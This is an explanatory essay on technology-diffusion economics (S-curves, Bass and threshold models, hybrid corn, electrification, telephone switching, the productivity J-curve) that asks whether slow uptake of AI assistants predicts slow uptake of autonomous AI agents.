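# Does slow adoption of AI assistants predict slow adoption of autonomous AI?

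## The question and the terms it needs

After a new technology first works, it usually takes years before most of its possible users rely on it. Economists call this spread diffusion. Hall and Khan (2003) write in *Adoption of New Technology* that invention often looks like a single jump, while diffusion is continuous and rather slow, and that diffusion sets the pace of economic growth. Anyone who forecasts the effects of AI therefore has to estimate both when AI systems will be able to do a given kind of work and how long firms, public bodies and households will then take to hand that work over to them.

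Direct evidence for the second estimate is scarce, because the systems that matter most to forecasters are new or do not exist yet. Many forecasters look instead at the AI tools that people have had for some years, such as chatbots and programs that suggest text or code, and reason from those to more capable systems. The inference runs in three steps:

1. AI assistants are spreading slowly through the economy.
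2. Whatever slows them will also slow AI that works on its own.
3. So AI will transform the economy only long after it becomes capable of doing so.

For example, the trading firm Citadel Securities published *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) in reply to a widely read scenario of mass job losses by 2028. The firm's analysts reasoned that if AI were about to displace workers, surveys would show daily use of AI at work rising sharply. They found that daily use was stable and concluded that there was little evidence of imminent displacement.

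Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the fullest case for slow effects in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They split the path from laboratory to economy into invention (new methods), innovation (products built on them), adoption (a person or firm's decision to use a product) and diffusion (the wider social process by which adoption grows). They expect transformative effects to take decades. Their evidence goes beyond chatbots to include the electrification of factories and the caution of hospitals and courts towards complex prediction software. In a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they defend a strong form of the inference's second step, arguing that better capabilities will not overcome the barriers to diffusion. The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Why I think AI take-off is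 relatively slow*, also appeals to the history of electricity, which he says took up to forty years to spread, but he expects AI to spread faster.

Others accept that uptake is slow but reject the conclusion. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that firms outside software get limited value from AI because the models cannot yet do most of what employees do, and that talk of slow diffusion obscures this. Firms hire people all the time, he argues, and AI with human-like abilities would be easier to take on than a new employee. Borrowing from the researcher Steven Byrnes, he compares such AI to skilled, enterprising immigrants, who find a place in an economy at once without the economy reorganising around them. Patel and the Princeton authors mostly agree on how little people use AI but disagree about why.

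### Assistants, agents and transformative AI

A *precursor tool* is a weaker technology that does part of what a later, stronger one does. The stronger one is its *successor*. A spell-checker is a precursor to a program that rewrites a whole letter, because it marks the misspelt words and leaves the rest to the writer. The terms relate two technologies used for the same kind of work, so one tool can be both a precursor and a successor. The spell-checker, for example, was a successor to the printed dictionary.

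An *assistant*, often sold as a "copilot", suggests, drafts or answers while a person directs each step. For example, a code completion tool proposes the next few lines as a programmer types, and the programmer accepts, changes or ignores them.

An *agent* carries out a task of many steps with little direction. Given a bug report, for example, a coding agent searches the program for the cause, edits the code, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. *Full autonomy* means that the system completes the task without needing a person while it runs, as a driverless taxi does when it crosses town with nobody driving it, in the car or remotely. An agent that must stop for approval before each change does not meet this standard. Whether an agent is fully autonomous depends more on the task than on the product, since the same agent might sort a company's incoming mail unsupervised but need a clerk's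 approval for every payment.

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined *transformative AI* in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). His short definition is AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also gave a longer definition that AI can meet in several ways, one of which is being able to do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, without human help and at roughly the cost of human workers.

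AI meets the short definition only once the economy has changed, whereas a system could meet the longer one on the day it leaves the laboratory. If steam engines had stayed in a few mines, they would still have been capable machines, but nobody would speak of an industrial revolution. Karnofsky thought that anything meeting the longer definition would quite likely meet the short one too. The argument from slow adoption of assistants is about how many years would pass between AI meeting the longer definition and meeting the short one.

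A *leading indicator* is a quantity that people can measure now and that tends to change before the quantity they care about. For example, builders apply for building permits months before they build, so construction tends to fall after permits do. Permits work as an indicator because almost every new house needs one first, and they would fail if builders could skip that stage. Forecasters who reason from assistants to agents treat assistant use as a leading indicator of agent use.

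### The S-shaped curve

When economists plot the share of possible users who have adopted a technology against time, the line often looks like a stretched S. It rises slowly at first, then steeply, and flattens as it nears its limit. In the classic study, *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) examined a higher-yielding seed that American farmers took up at very different times in different places. He fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the data for each state and crop district and summarized the differences among them with three numbers. The origin is the date at which the spread begins, defined as when hybrids reached 10% of the corn acreage (Stokey 2018, *Technology Diffusion*). The slope is how fast adoption rises, and the ceiling is the share at which it levels off. Griliches (1960) reported similar patterns for several kinds of farm machinery and for doctors' use of new drugs.

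Suppose a technology follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% and takes three years to go from 2% of users to 10%. It then needs about four years to reach 50%, another four to reach 90%, and three more to reach 98%. It gains fewer than three percentage points a year at first and about ten a year in the middle. A forecaster who extends the first years in a straight line will guess far too low, and one who extends the middle years will guess too high. Citadel Securities attributed the second mistake to financial markets.

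Peyton Young notes in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations* that adoption frequently, but not always, follows an S-curve. In one family of explanations Young describes, people adopt at different times because they differ, for example in what they would gain or must pay. A single early reading does not determine the rest of the curve, because ten percent adoption may be the start of a climb to 90% or close to the highest level the technology will ever reach.

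### How many users, and how much use

The *adoption rate* is the share of possible users who use a technology at all. *Intensity of use* is how much they use it, and for how much of their work. Suppose that all firms are the same size, that staff work 40 hours a week, and that 70% of firms have adopted an AI tool, which their staff use for an average of 1.5 hours a week. The adoption rate is 70%, but staff in those firms use the tool for only 3.75% of their working time, which is about 2.6% of working time across all firms.

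In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four rich countries. They found that 69% of firms used some form of AI, while the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. The share of firms using AI and the hours of use can also grow at different speeds. In the British part of the survey, the share of firms using AI rose by about a sixth in less than a year, from 61% to 71%, while executives' weekly hours rose by about half.

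Economists who study countries make the same distinction under other names. In *The Intensive Margin of Technology Adoption*, Comin and Mestieri call the date when a country adopts a technology the extensive margin, and the number of units it then uses, relative to the size of its economy, the intensive margin. A country with a single telephone exchange has adopted the telephone, even if most of its people have never made a call.

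Whether assistants are spreading slowly depends heavily on whether a forecaster means how many people use them or how intensively they are used. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, discuss a survey that found 40% of American adults using generative AI by August 2024, two years after the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached only 20% in three years. They object that this comparison ignores hours of use and the high price of early computers, and that 40% adoption translated into only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Careful writers who call AI adoption slow are mostly referring to this intensity of use.

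### What slow uptake might mean

Some obstacles would slow the adoption of any AI system, however good. A hospital with patient records in incompatible formats will struggle to use either an assistant or an autonomous agent, and laws that require a physician's signature apply to both. These are *shared barriers*. Where they explain the slow adoption of assistants, that slow adoption is a reason to expect slow adoption of agents. It is unclear how many barriers are shared. Steve Newman, in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, suggests that advocates of fast change could argue that AI may adapt itself to a job, whereas earlier technologies forced firms to redesign the job around them.

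Alternatively, the weaker tool may not be worth its cost yet. If an assistant saves an employee ten minutes a day but the employee spends eight of them checking its work, the firm has little reason to pay for licences and training. A user's *adoption threshold* is the performance or cost at which a technology becomes worthwhile for that user. An agent that does the whole task may reach a threshold that the assistant never did, and low use of the assistant would then be poor evidence about adoption of the agent. Patel gives this kind of explanation.

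Users may also wait because they expect something better. A firm may put off adopting this year's product if it thinks next year's will make the training worthless. Some firms will go directly to the successor, as many households bought a mobile phone without ever having had a landline. This is called *leapfrogging*, and it can happen through new firms as well as old ones. *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), a reply to Citadel Securities on the economics blog Offsetting Behaviour, accepts that established institutions adopt slowly but raises the possibility that newcomers will overtake them. Suppose an industry's old firms employ 990 people and a newcomer employs ten, and only the newcomer's staff work mainly through AI. If the newcomer wins 30% of the customers, a survey will find only 1% of workers relying on AI, although AI already produces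 much of what people buy from the industry.

These explanations can all apply to one firm at once. A law office may face confidentiality rules, find AI drafts too unreliable and be waiting for the next version, and its low usage will look the same whichever reason matters most.

The adoption figure may also be wrong. Yotzov and colleagues attribute a more than tenfold gap between recent estimates of AI adoption to differences in survey timing, question wording, the mix of firms, and respondents' knowledge and incentives. Surveys can undercount adoption because, as the Stanford Digital Economy Lab warns, self-reports may miss AI built into other products, such as spell-checking and autocomplete. Other statistics make adoption look faster than it is. In their *Guide*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to a popular chart in which ChatGPT reaches 100 million users in about two months, because it counts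 curious first-time visitors and ends before anyone could have reorganised their work.

### Who adopts first, and how fast everyone does

Assistant use might help predict *who* will adopt agents first and *how fast* agents will spread among everyone, but even a sound leading indicator may support only one of these forecasts. In S-curve terms, the first forecast concerns the order in which groups reach their origins, and the second concerns the slope and the ceiling.

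Firms can adopt two technologies in the same order but at different speeds. Suppose three firms adopt an assistant one, four and nine years after it goes on sale, and later adopt an agent one, four and nine months after that goes on sale. The assistant's adoption times would correctly predict the order in which the firms adopt the agent, but would overestimate each firm's delay by a factor of twelve. The speed could also stay the same while the order changes. The agent might again take nine years to reach all three firms, but start with the firm that had adopted the assistant last, because that firm had no older system to replace.

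The two forecasts also rest on different evidence. Yotzov and colleagues found that larger, more productive and better-paying firms were more likely to use AI, and older firms less likely. If the same traits help a firm use agents, this pattern suggests where agents will appear first, and a company selling agents could use it to plan its sales. A government preparing for job losses needs to know how fast adoption will happen, as does anyone who concludes that transformative AI will arrive long after the capability exists.

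## Two models of why adoption is slow

How fast a successor will spread depends partly on why its precursor spread slowly. Economists have two main explanations for slow adoption. In the *contagion model*, most people would benefit from the technology from the start, but they adopt it only after learning about it, often from existing users. In the *threshold model*, people know about the technology from the start, and each adopts it when it becomes worth the cost, which happens sooner for some than for others.

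### Learning from other users

Edwin Mansfield gave the contagion model its standard economic form in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (1961), where he tested it on how quickly firms in four industries adopted twelve innovations. David (2003) explains the reasoning in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*. Suppose that firms meet at random and that a share F of them already uses a new machine. News of the machine spreads only when a user meets a non-user, and the chance of that is proportional to F × (1 − F). Few meetings spread the news at 2% adoption, because users are scarce, or at 98%, because almost everyone has already heard it. If a fixed fraction of those who hear the news adopt the machine, F follows the logistic S-curve.

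Taken literally, this model can never get started, because if F is zero there is nobody to learn from. Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, added people who adopt without anyone's example. In *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) he tested the result on eleven consumer durables and found that it predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well. His equation is

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

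where

- F is the share of eventual users who have adopted by time t, from 0 to 1;
- dF/dt is the speed at which that share grows, here per year;
- 1 − F is the share who have not adopted yet;
- p, the *coefficient of innovation*, is the rate at which non-users adopt regardless of how many others have done so, for instance because of advertising;
- q, the *coefficient of imitation*, measures how much that rate rises as other people adopt.

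The term p + qF is therefore the rate at which the remaining non-users adopt at a given moment. F is measured only among people who will eventually adopt, so a forecaster has to estimate the number of those people separately.

For example, if p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, non-users adopt at a rate of 3% a year at launch. Once half of the eventual users have adopted, the rate is 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.5, or 22% a year. The time to reach half is ln(2 + q/p)/(p + q), or about 6.5 years. Adoption reaches 4% after one year, 9% after two, and 90% after nearly twelve.

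These values are within the range of published averages. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, an online marketing text, lists averages for p between 0.0007 and 0.03 and for q between 0.38 and 0.53. The result depends heavily on p. With p = 0.001 and q = 0.51, which the same text gives as averages for developed countries, it takes about twelve years for half of the users to adopt. Imitation is stronger in this case, but adoption starts slowly because few people try the product on their own initiative.

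### Waiting until it pays

The economic historian Paul David developed the threshold model in the 1960s to explain why American farmers were slow to buy mechanical reapers. He assumed that every farmer knew about the machine and wanted to keep costs down. Farmers differed in how much grain they grew, and the reaper's fixed cost made it a bad purchase below a certain acreage, so small farmers had good reason to keep cutting by hand.

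The adoption rate in this model is the share of users for whom the benefit exceeds the cost. Suppose an AI assistant costs a firm $1,000 per employee per year, including training and the time spent checking its output, and the median firm's benefit is $250. Suppose also that benefits across firms follow a log-normal distribution with σ = 1, which means that the logarithm of the benefit has a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 1. About two thirds of firms then have a benefit between $90 and $680. Only about 8% have a benefit of at least $1,000, four times the median, which they need to break even. The other 92% could decline the assistant even if they were fully informed about it.

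Now suppose that an agent arrives at the same cost and is worth four times as much to every firm. The median benefit is now $1,000, so the agent pays for 50% of firms. If the agent is worth ten times as much as the assistant, it pays for about 82%. These figures are also illustrative. The formula behind them is

share adopting = Φ(ln(m)/σ)

where m is the median benefit divided by the cost and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the function that gives the share of a bell curve lying below a given point.

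In this model, adoption changes over time when the threshold moves, which happens when the technology improves or gets cheaper, or when users' circumstances change. For the reaper, wages rose relative to the cost of the machine, and its maker improved the design. David shows that if benefits have a suitable bell-like distribution and the threshold falls at a steady percentage rate, adoption again follows a logistic curve. Its slope is the product of how fast the threshold falls and a measure of how similar users are. If users are nearly identical, a small price cut can bring in most of them at once.

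Expected improvements raise the threshold. David and a colleague, Olsen, worked out when a fully informed firm should buy a durable machine whose price is falling. The firm should wait until a year's profit from the machine exceeds the interest on its price plus that year's drop in price. If a machine costs $100,000, the interest rate is 5% and the price is stable, the machine has to earn more than $5,000 a year to be worth buying now. If buyers expect the price to fall by 20% over the next year, it has to earn more than $25,000. Many firms that could already use the machine at a profit will hold off, so rapid progress in a technology can slow its adoption for a while.

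### One curve and two forecasts

Both models can produce an S-curve, so a forecaster often cannot tell from the curve alone which one applies. The table compares the contagion example above (p = 0.03, q = 0.38) with a threshold example in which the median benefit is a quarter of the cost in year two and the ratio of benefit to cost rises by 35% a year.

| Years since launch | Contagion model | Threshold model |
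|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 8% |
| 4 | 23% | 22% |
| 6 | 44% | 43% |
| 8 | 65% | 66% |
| 10 | 81% | 84% |

The two curves never differ by more than four percentage points, which is less than the usual difference between surveys of AI use. David calls such models observationally equivalent, and he describes another in which no firm ever changes its methods. Firms that start with the new, cheaper technique earn more, reinvest their profits and grow faster, so the share of output made with it rises along the same logistic curve.

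Suppose a successor worth four times as much as the assistant goes on sale in year two at the same cost. In the contagion model, if p and q are the same for both products, adoption starts over. The successor reaches 9% of its eventual users two years after launch and half of them after 6.5 years. In the threshold model, the successor is worth its cost to half of all firms at launch, and to 73% two years later if it improves as quickly as the assistant did. A forecaster who sees 8% of firms using assistants could defend either prediction.

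The contagion model allows p and q to differ between technologies, and Mansfield linked the speed of imitation to profit. A more valuable successor could therefore have a higher q, although doubling q in the example only shortens the time to reach 50% adoption from 6.5 years to 4.2. The threshold forecast ignores the time firms need to buy and install the technology, and it depends on cost as much as on value. If the successor is worth four times as much but costs eight times as much, because it needs more supervision or new software, it is profitable for only 2% of firms.

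The threshold forecast also depends on how widely benefits vary across firms, which a single adoption rate does not determine. An 8% adoption rate is consistent with σ = 0.5 and a median firm that would recover half the cost, or with σ = 2 and a median firm that would recover a sixteenth. A successor worth four times as much at the same cost would pay off for 92% of firms in the first case and 24% in the second.

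### Successive generations of a product

Marketing researchers have tried to forecast one generation of a product from the one before it. Norton and Bass (1987) set out the best-known method in *A Diffusion Theory Model of Adoption and Substitution for Successive Generations*. Each new generation finds users of its own and also takes users from the old one. With two generations, their model is

users of the old generation = m₁F(t) × [1 − F(t − τ)]

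users of the new generation = F(t − τ) × [m₂ + m₁F(t)]

Here t is the time since the old generation launched, and τ is the delay before the new one appears. The old generation could eventually have had m₁ users, and the new one makes m₂ more possible. F is the Bass curve described above, with the same p and q for both generations.

Suppose that 1,000 firms could use the old product, that the new one would suit a further 500, and that it arrives two years later. With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, 213 firms use the old product and 62 the new one in year four. In year ten, 283 use the old product and 856 the new one. The new product overtakes the old one, but its adoption follows the same curve two years later. Slow adoption of the old product also limits the new one, because the new product can take over from the old one only as many users as the old one would have gained by that date.

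Norton and Bass tested the model on memory chips by estimating its parameters from part of the shipment data and projecting later shipments. Their success with chips is weaker evidence about AI agents, because a computer maker uses a larger memory chip much as it used the previous one, whereas a firm that replaces an assistant with an agent changes what its staff do.

The model also doesn't separate leapfroggers, who would have bought the old product but go straight to the new one, from people who already own the old product. It counts both as users whom the new generation takes from the old one. A later version, in *A Generalized Norton–Bass Model for Multigeneration Diffusion*, counts the two groups separately.

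*The Diffusion of Successive Generations of a Technology* (Islam and Meade, 1997) questions whether p and q carry over from one generation to the next and proposes a more general model. Some marketing researchers have found that imitation is stronger in later generations but that buyers are slow to start upgrading, especially when the old generation has been on sale for a long time.

The most direct test concerns the early years of a product. *Growth Acceleration across Technology Generations* (Stremersch and Muller, 2007) examined 41 technology generations in 13 markets and recorded how long each took to reach takeoff, the point at which sales begin to rise sharply. Later generations might take off sooner because buyers already know the kind of product, or because all products take off sooner than they used to. *Does new product growth accelerate across technology generations?* (Stremersch,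 Muller and Peres, 2010) separated the two effects and found that takeoff accelerated with the passage of time but not with the change of generation. The result held for both business and consumer products.

This finding counts against expecting agents to spread quickly just because firms have already used assistants. But it is an average over many successors, most of which were improved versions of a similar product. It cannot show how buyers respond when a successor is worth ten times as much as its precursor, which is when the threshold model predicts a sudden change.

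*Diffusion of new technology* (Götz and Åstebro, 2006) instead models adoption as a profit decision, in which competing firms choose which generation of a technology to adopt and when. In some conditions, a firm does best to skip a generation and buy the next one while other firms are still installing the one it skipped.

### What hybrid corn showed

Griliches studied hybrid corn before either model took its modern form, and his results are early evidence that profit governs the speed of adoption. Farmers in Iowa, the centre of the Corn Belt, planted hybrid seed on 6% of their corn acreage in 1935 and 90% in 1940. Across the United States, the same change took more than two decades.

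Much of the national delay in adopting hybrid corn came from suppliers. Breeders had to develop separate varieties for each soil and climate, and seed companies went first to the areas where they expected to sell the most. Farmers in much of the South had no good hybrids to buy until the mid-1940s. Griliches warned against blaming these farmers for being slow in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960).

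Even after good seed went on sale, farmers in different places adopted it at different speeds. The slopes in Griliches's doctoral thesis imply that adoption took about four years to go from 12% to 88% of its eventual level in Iowa, and nearly twelve in Tennessee. He tried to explain these differences with measures of profit. He estimated that hybrids raised yields by about the same percentage everywhere, 15% to 20%, so they added more bushels per acre where yields were already high. They also added more income per farm where farmers grew more corn. Those two factors accounted for 57% to 69% of the variation in speed, depending on the measure and on whether he compared states or districts.

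Griliches gave two reasons for the link. People react faster to a larger reward, and they need less time to notice a large difference than a small one. The second reason is about learning, and Iowa farmers behaved as though they were learning, since almost none planted all their corn with hybrid seed the first time they tried it. The final levels of adoption fit the threshold model better. In the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, use settled at 30% to 60% of the acreage because the seed was profitable only on the better or irrigated land.

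Rural sociologists objected to this emphasis on profit. Two of them, Ryan and Gross, had interviewed Iowa farmers and reported in 1943 that many practical and personal considerations shaped the farmers' decisions. Griliches wrote in 1957 that he expected such influences to cancel out in the long run and across the country, leaving economic factors to determine the pattern. His critics replied in *Rural Sociology* that he had neglected how well the new seed fitted farmers' existing practices and beliefs, and how persuasive information about it reached them.

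Griliches answered that these things affected profit, or farmers' perception of it, and that setting them against profit was a "false dichotomy". He had already added an index of farmers' standard of living to his analysis of the states, and it had not helped explain the speed of adoption. He conceded that his data could hardly separate the effects of poor corn land from those of poor people, because the two usually went together in the United States. David recalls that economists and sociologists each claimed to have won the argument.

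David thinks Griliches undermined his own account in his reply. If the fit with existing practices affects profit, then profit differs from farm to farm. To get the full benefit of hybrid corn, a farmer needed fertiliser and the equipment to store it, more water, better weed control, and enough cash to buy new seed after a bad harvest. A well-informed farmer who lacked these might sensibly refuse to plant it, and would switch only if something other than knowledge changed. This reasoning led David to the threshold model, in which the slope of the S-curve need not measure a technology's profitability. The slopes that Griliches explained by profit may therefore have had another cause.

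The economic historian Richard Sutch later questioned whether early hybrids were profitable. *The Impact of the 1936 Corn Belt Drought on American Farmers' Adoption* (Sutch 2011) reexamines field trials in which Iowa farmers grew hybrid and ordinary corn side by side. Between 1926 and 1933 the hybrids yielded about 9% more on average, and only 7% more in the district that adopted them first. That meant fewer than four extra bushels per acre for a typical farmer and perhaps six for the best farmers. Hybrid seed cost about $2 per acre, and corn sold for 32 cents a bushel in the early 1930s, so a farmer needed more than six extra bushels per acre to recover the cost.

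Sutch attributes much of the early adoption to promotion. Henry A. Wallace, who became Secretary of Agriculture in 1933, had founded the largest hybrid seed company, and his department publicised the seed. The company's salesmen typically offered one farmer on each lane enough seed for half his land, in return for half of the extra crop, and hoped that the neighbours would notice.

In the severe drought of 1936, hybrids yielded about twice as much as ordinary corn in many parts of Iowa. The next year, the share of Illinois acreage planted with hybrid seed rose by 22 percentage points. According to Sutch, seed companies spent the income from these sales on research, which produced varieties that were clearly better in normal years too, and most of the remaining farmers switched. Farmers learned about the seed from the drought, as in the contagion model, and the sales that followed paid for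 the development of seed that was worth buying, as in the threshold model.

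## Barriers that carry over from the weaker tool to the stronger one

The contagion and threshold models cover only the decision to adopt. But most new technologies earn little until their users have also paid for new routines, usable data, training and equipment. Economists call this spending *complementary investment*. It raises the cost that a technology's benefits must exceed, and it takes time even when a firm's managers are certain that the technology will be profitable. Where an agent needs the same investment as an assistant, that investment is a barrier to adopting either.

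### From purchase to payoff

Suppose an insurer buys an assistant that summarises claims and drafts replies for its clerks. If a supervisor still signs every letter, faster drafting only lengthens the supervisor's queue, so the insurer has to rearrange who checks what before it gains anything. It also has to convert old policies from scanned letters into a form that software can read, and teach the clerks which drafts to distrust. Its lawyers must settle who pays when a wrong summary leads to a wrong refusal, and the regulator may want to approve the new procedure. The insurer has to pay for all of this before it saves any money.

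An agent that settles claims on its own would need most of the same steps, but it could carry out some of them itself.

| Step | Does an agent need it? | Could the agent do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Redesigning the work | Yes, and the change is larger, because someone or something must take over the clerk's other duties | Partly. It can map procedures and write software, but managers have to agree to the change |
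| Preparing data | Yes | Largely, if the firm gives it access to the records |
| Training staff | Less, because fewer people operate it | Partly. It can answer questions about its own work |
| Settling liability and rules | Yes, and more strictly, because no person approves each decision | Hardly. It can draft the documents, but courts, regulators and insurers decide |

Better agents should be able to do more of the first three steps. Liability and rules depend on other people's consent.

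A barrier that carries over may delay the agent for less time than it delayed the assistant. Suppose the insurer bought its assistant in 2023 and needs six years to clean up its records, so the assistant starts to pay off in 2029. An agent that goes on sale in 2026 and needs the same records also starts to pay off in 2029, after three years instead of six. A forecast based on the assistant's payoff date would then be right, but one based on its lag would be three years too late. If the agent calls for a new division of labour, however, the insurer has to redesign the work again, and the years it spent fitting clerks around the assistant may help little.

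### Electric motors in factories

A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a steel drive shaft running the length of the building (BBC, *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*). Electric motors first drove factory machinery in the early 1880s, yet in 1900 they supplied less than 5% of mechanical drive power in American factories. Devine (1983) estimates that steam engines still provided about 80% of drive capacity at the time. Electricity had overtaken steam by 1920 and reached 78% in 1929.

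For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, the benefits of electricity hardly showed in productivity statistics. Paul David explained the delay in a 1990 paper that compared the electric dynamo with the computer. Factory owners who replaced the steam engine with one big motor kept the shafts, the belts and the building, and gained little. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor add that firms also had to give workers more autonomy and change how they hired and trained them. Firms in many industries learned how to do this by experiment. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, date the surge in manufacturing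 productivity to the years after the First World War and attribute it to the new kind of factory.

The single big motor was a kind of precursor to individual motors, since it did part of what they did later. Its slow spread was a poor guide to the speed of later adoption, because electricity's share of drive power rose from under 5% in 1900 to 78% in 1929. But the need to redesign the factory carried over, since an owner who had electrified the old shaft still had to rebuild the floor around individual motors. David noted that many owners had good reason to keep steam plants that still worked, so the new layouts spread first in fast-growing industries that were building new factories anyway.

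### Telephone switching

In early telephone exchanges, an operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch in 1889 that connected calls without an operator, but AT&T, which dominated the American telephone business, did not finish installing such switches until 1978. AT&T had capital, sophisticated managers and its own equipment factory, so the usual explanations for slow adoption do not apply. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) investigates the delay using company records.

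For the first thirty years, adoption was slow partly because of the mechanical switch itself. In pilot tests in the early 1900s, AT&T found no real savings over manual operation, which was fast and accurate. In 1917 the company began advising its local subsidiaries to install mechanical switches in large cities, where its engineers expected to need 70% to 80% fewer operators. The first dial telephones went into service in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Dial service reached 32% of AT&T's network by 1930 and 60% by 1940.

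The rest of the early delay came from everything the operator did besides connecting calls. She timed the call, wrote the billing ticket, and helped callers who had a wrong number or a bad line. To replace her, AT&T needed new ways to do each of these things, as well as new handsets, new directories and often new buildings. Callers were used to asking for an exchange by name, so AT&T put letters on the dial to let them spell the start of the name. It used newspapers, radio and film previews to teach the public to dial. Regulators had to accept prices that reflected the cost of machines instead of wages, and Congress held hearings on the lost jobs.

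After 1919 the main obstacle was cost. The number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of subscribers, so 45,000 subscribers make more than a billion pairs. Manual service therefore became most difficult in big cities, where switching to dial saved the most money. It saved little in small rural exchanges. Dial service spread as the equipment improved and the towns grew. This pattern fits David's threshold model, applied within a single company, and accounts for most of the ninety years.

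Mechanical switching was hard to introduce partly because it removed the telephone operator, who was at the centre of the work. An AI assistant leaves the worker in place, so it disrupts less. If the comparison holds, agents face higher organisational barriers than assistants do, and a forecast of agent adoption based on assistants would be too optimistic. But a mechanical switch could do only one of the operator's jobs. A capable AI agent might also answer the caller's question and write the bill, making much of the reorganisation unnecessary.

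Feigenbaum and Gross think some automation is easier than this. They contrast tasks that interact with many others, such as connecting calls, with tasks that stand alone, such as washing clothes. They point out that vaccines and antibiotics spread quickly because doctors did not have to change how they practised. They also list hybrid corn as a technology that required no dramatic changes, although David stressed how much else a farmer needed to profit from it.

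AT&T was also a regulated monopoly for most of the period, so no rival could force it to automate. Feigenbaum and Gross reply that the rules rewarded investment in equipment and that the company's size should have made adoption easier. The smaller independent telephone companies did automate first, and some installed Strowger's switch in rural exchanges where they could not easily staff a switchboard day and night. They did not overtake AT&T, which bought many of them and served nearly 80% of American telephones by 1932. According to a history from the Richmond Fed, Bell managers believed that human operators were more flexible and attentive than any machine could be, and they disliked making customers do their own dialling.

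### Adoption lags across countries

Two American cases may not be typical, but economists have also measured delays across many technologies and countries. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, on average. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, Comin and Mestieri estimated an average lag of 42 years for 25 technologies in 139 countries. The World Intellectual Property Organization's *How do new technologies diffuse* added newer digital and energy technologies and estimated 41 years.

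These averages don't apply directly to AI, because lags have shortened. Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, found that differences between countries in use of a typical technology shrank by about 4% a year, which would halve them in about 17 years. The differences shrank three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones. The lags also measure how long a technology takes to first arrive in a country, and a chatbot is available to anyone with a phone and a connection almost as soon as its maker allows. The remaining difference between countries is how much people use it. In the study for the World Intellectual Property Organization, developing economies used technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones.

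Comin and colleagues also found that countries rank in much the same order from one technology to the next. A country that uses few telephones for its income group is likely to be behind in other technologies too. Shared barriers such as weak institutions and poor infrastructure would produce this pattern. It supports using one technology to predict who will adopt the next one early, but because adoption lags have shortened, it is a less reliable guide to how fast they will adopt it.

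### The productivity J-curve

Complementary investment also makes measured productivity dip before it climbs, a pattern that Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm's 100 employees make goods worth $10 million a year, and managers take ten of them off production for two years to redesign the work around a new technology. Output falls to $9 million a year while the wage bill stays the same, so measured productivity drops by 10%. The redesign is valuable, but statisticians mostly do not count it as output. When it is finished, the same 100 employees make goods worth $11.5 million a year, and measured productivity is 15% above where it started. This figure overstates the later improvement, because the firm is now using an asset that the statistics never recorded as an input.

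In July 2026 Elsie Peng, an economist at Goldman Sachs, estimated how computers affected productivity over time. She found a modest drag for four years, statistically significant gains only after eight, and a peak effect of about 0.6 percentage points in year twelve, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption*. Goldman estimates that each dollar spent on hardware needed at least $1.70 of further spending on software, data and reorganisation. Personal computers went on sale in 1981, but firms did not step up their spending on reorganisation until the mid-1990s. The industries that gained most were those that put most into redesigning their work, not the earliest buyers, so early adoption of computers was a poor guide to who would profit from them.

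If the release of ChatGPT in 2022 corresponds to the launch of the personal computer and AI follows the same timing, its first significant gains would come in about 2030 and peak in about 2034. Nobody knows whether the reorganisation that firms carry out for assistants will also prepare them for agents. If it does, those dates still apply. If agents need a separate redesign that begins in 2026, the gains would arrive in about 2034 and peak in about 2038.

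There are reasons to expect AI to move faster than computers did. Peng names two other causes of the computer delay. Chips and telecoms equipment stayed expensive throughout the 1980s, and applications such as the internet became valuable only once many people used them. Both matter less for a firm that rents AI by the month and can use it whether or not its competitors do. But she finds that investment in AI hardware is growing faster than computer investment grew at the same stage, while investment in reorganisation seems to be growing more slowly. Official figures may miss some spending on reorganisation. An Atlanta Fed survey implies about $280 billion of such spending in 2026.

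The J-curve describes when a technology raises productivity, not when people adopt it. In the early 1980s, most industries were rapidly increasing their purchases of computing equipment, though productivity had yet to respond. Weak productivity gains from AI assistants are therefore consistent with rapid adoption.

### The argument from normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor use this kind of evidence to forecast AI. They start by separating invention, innovation and diffusion, each of which has its own speed limit. They say their argument would hold even if researchers could speed up invention without limit.

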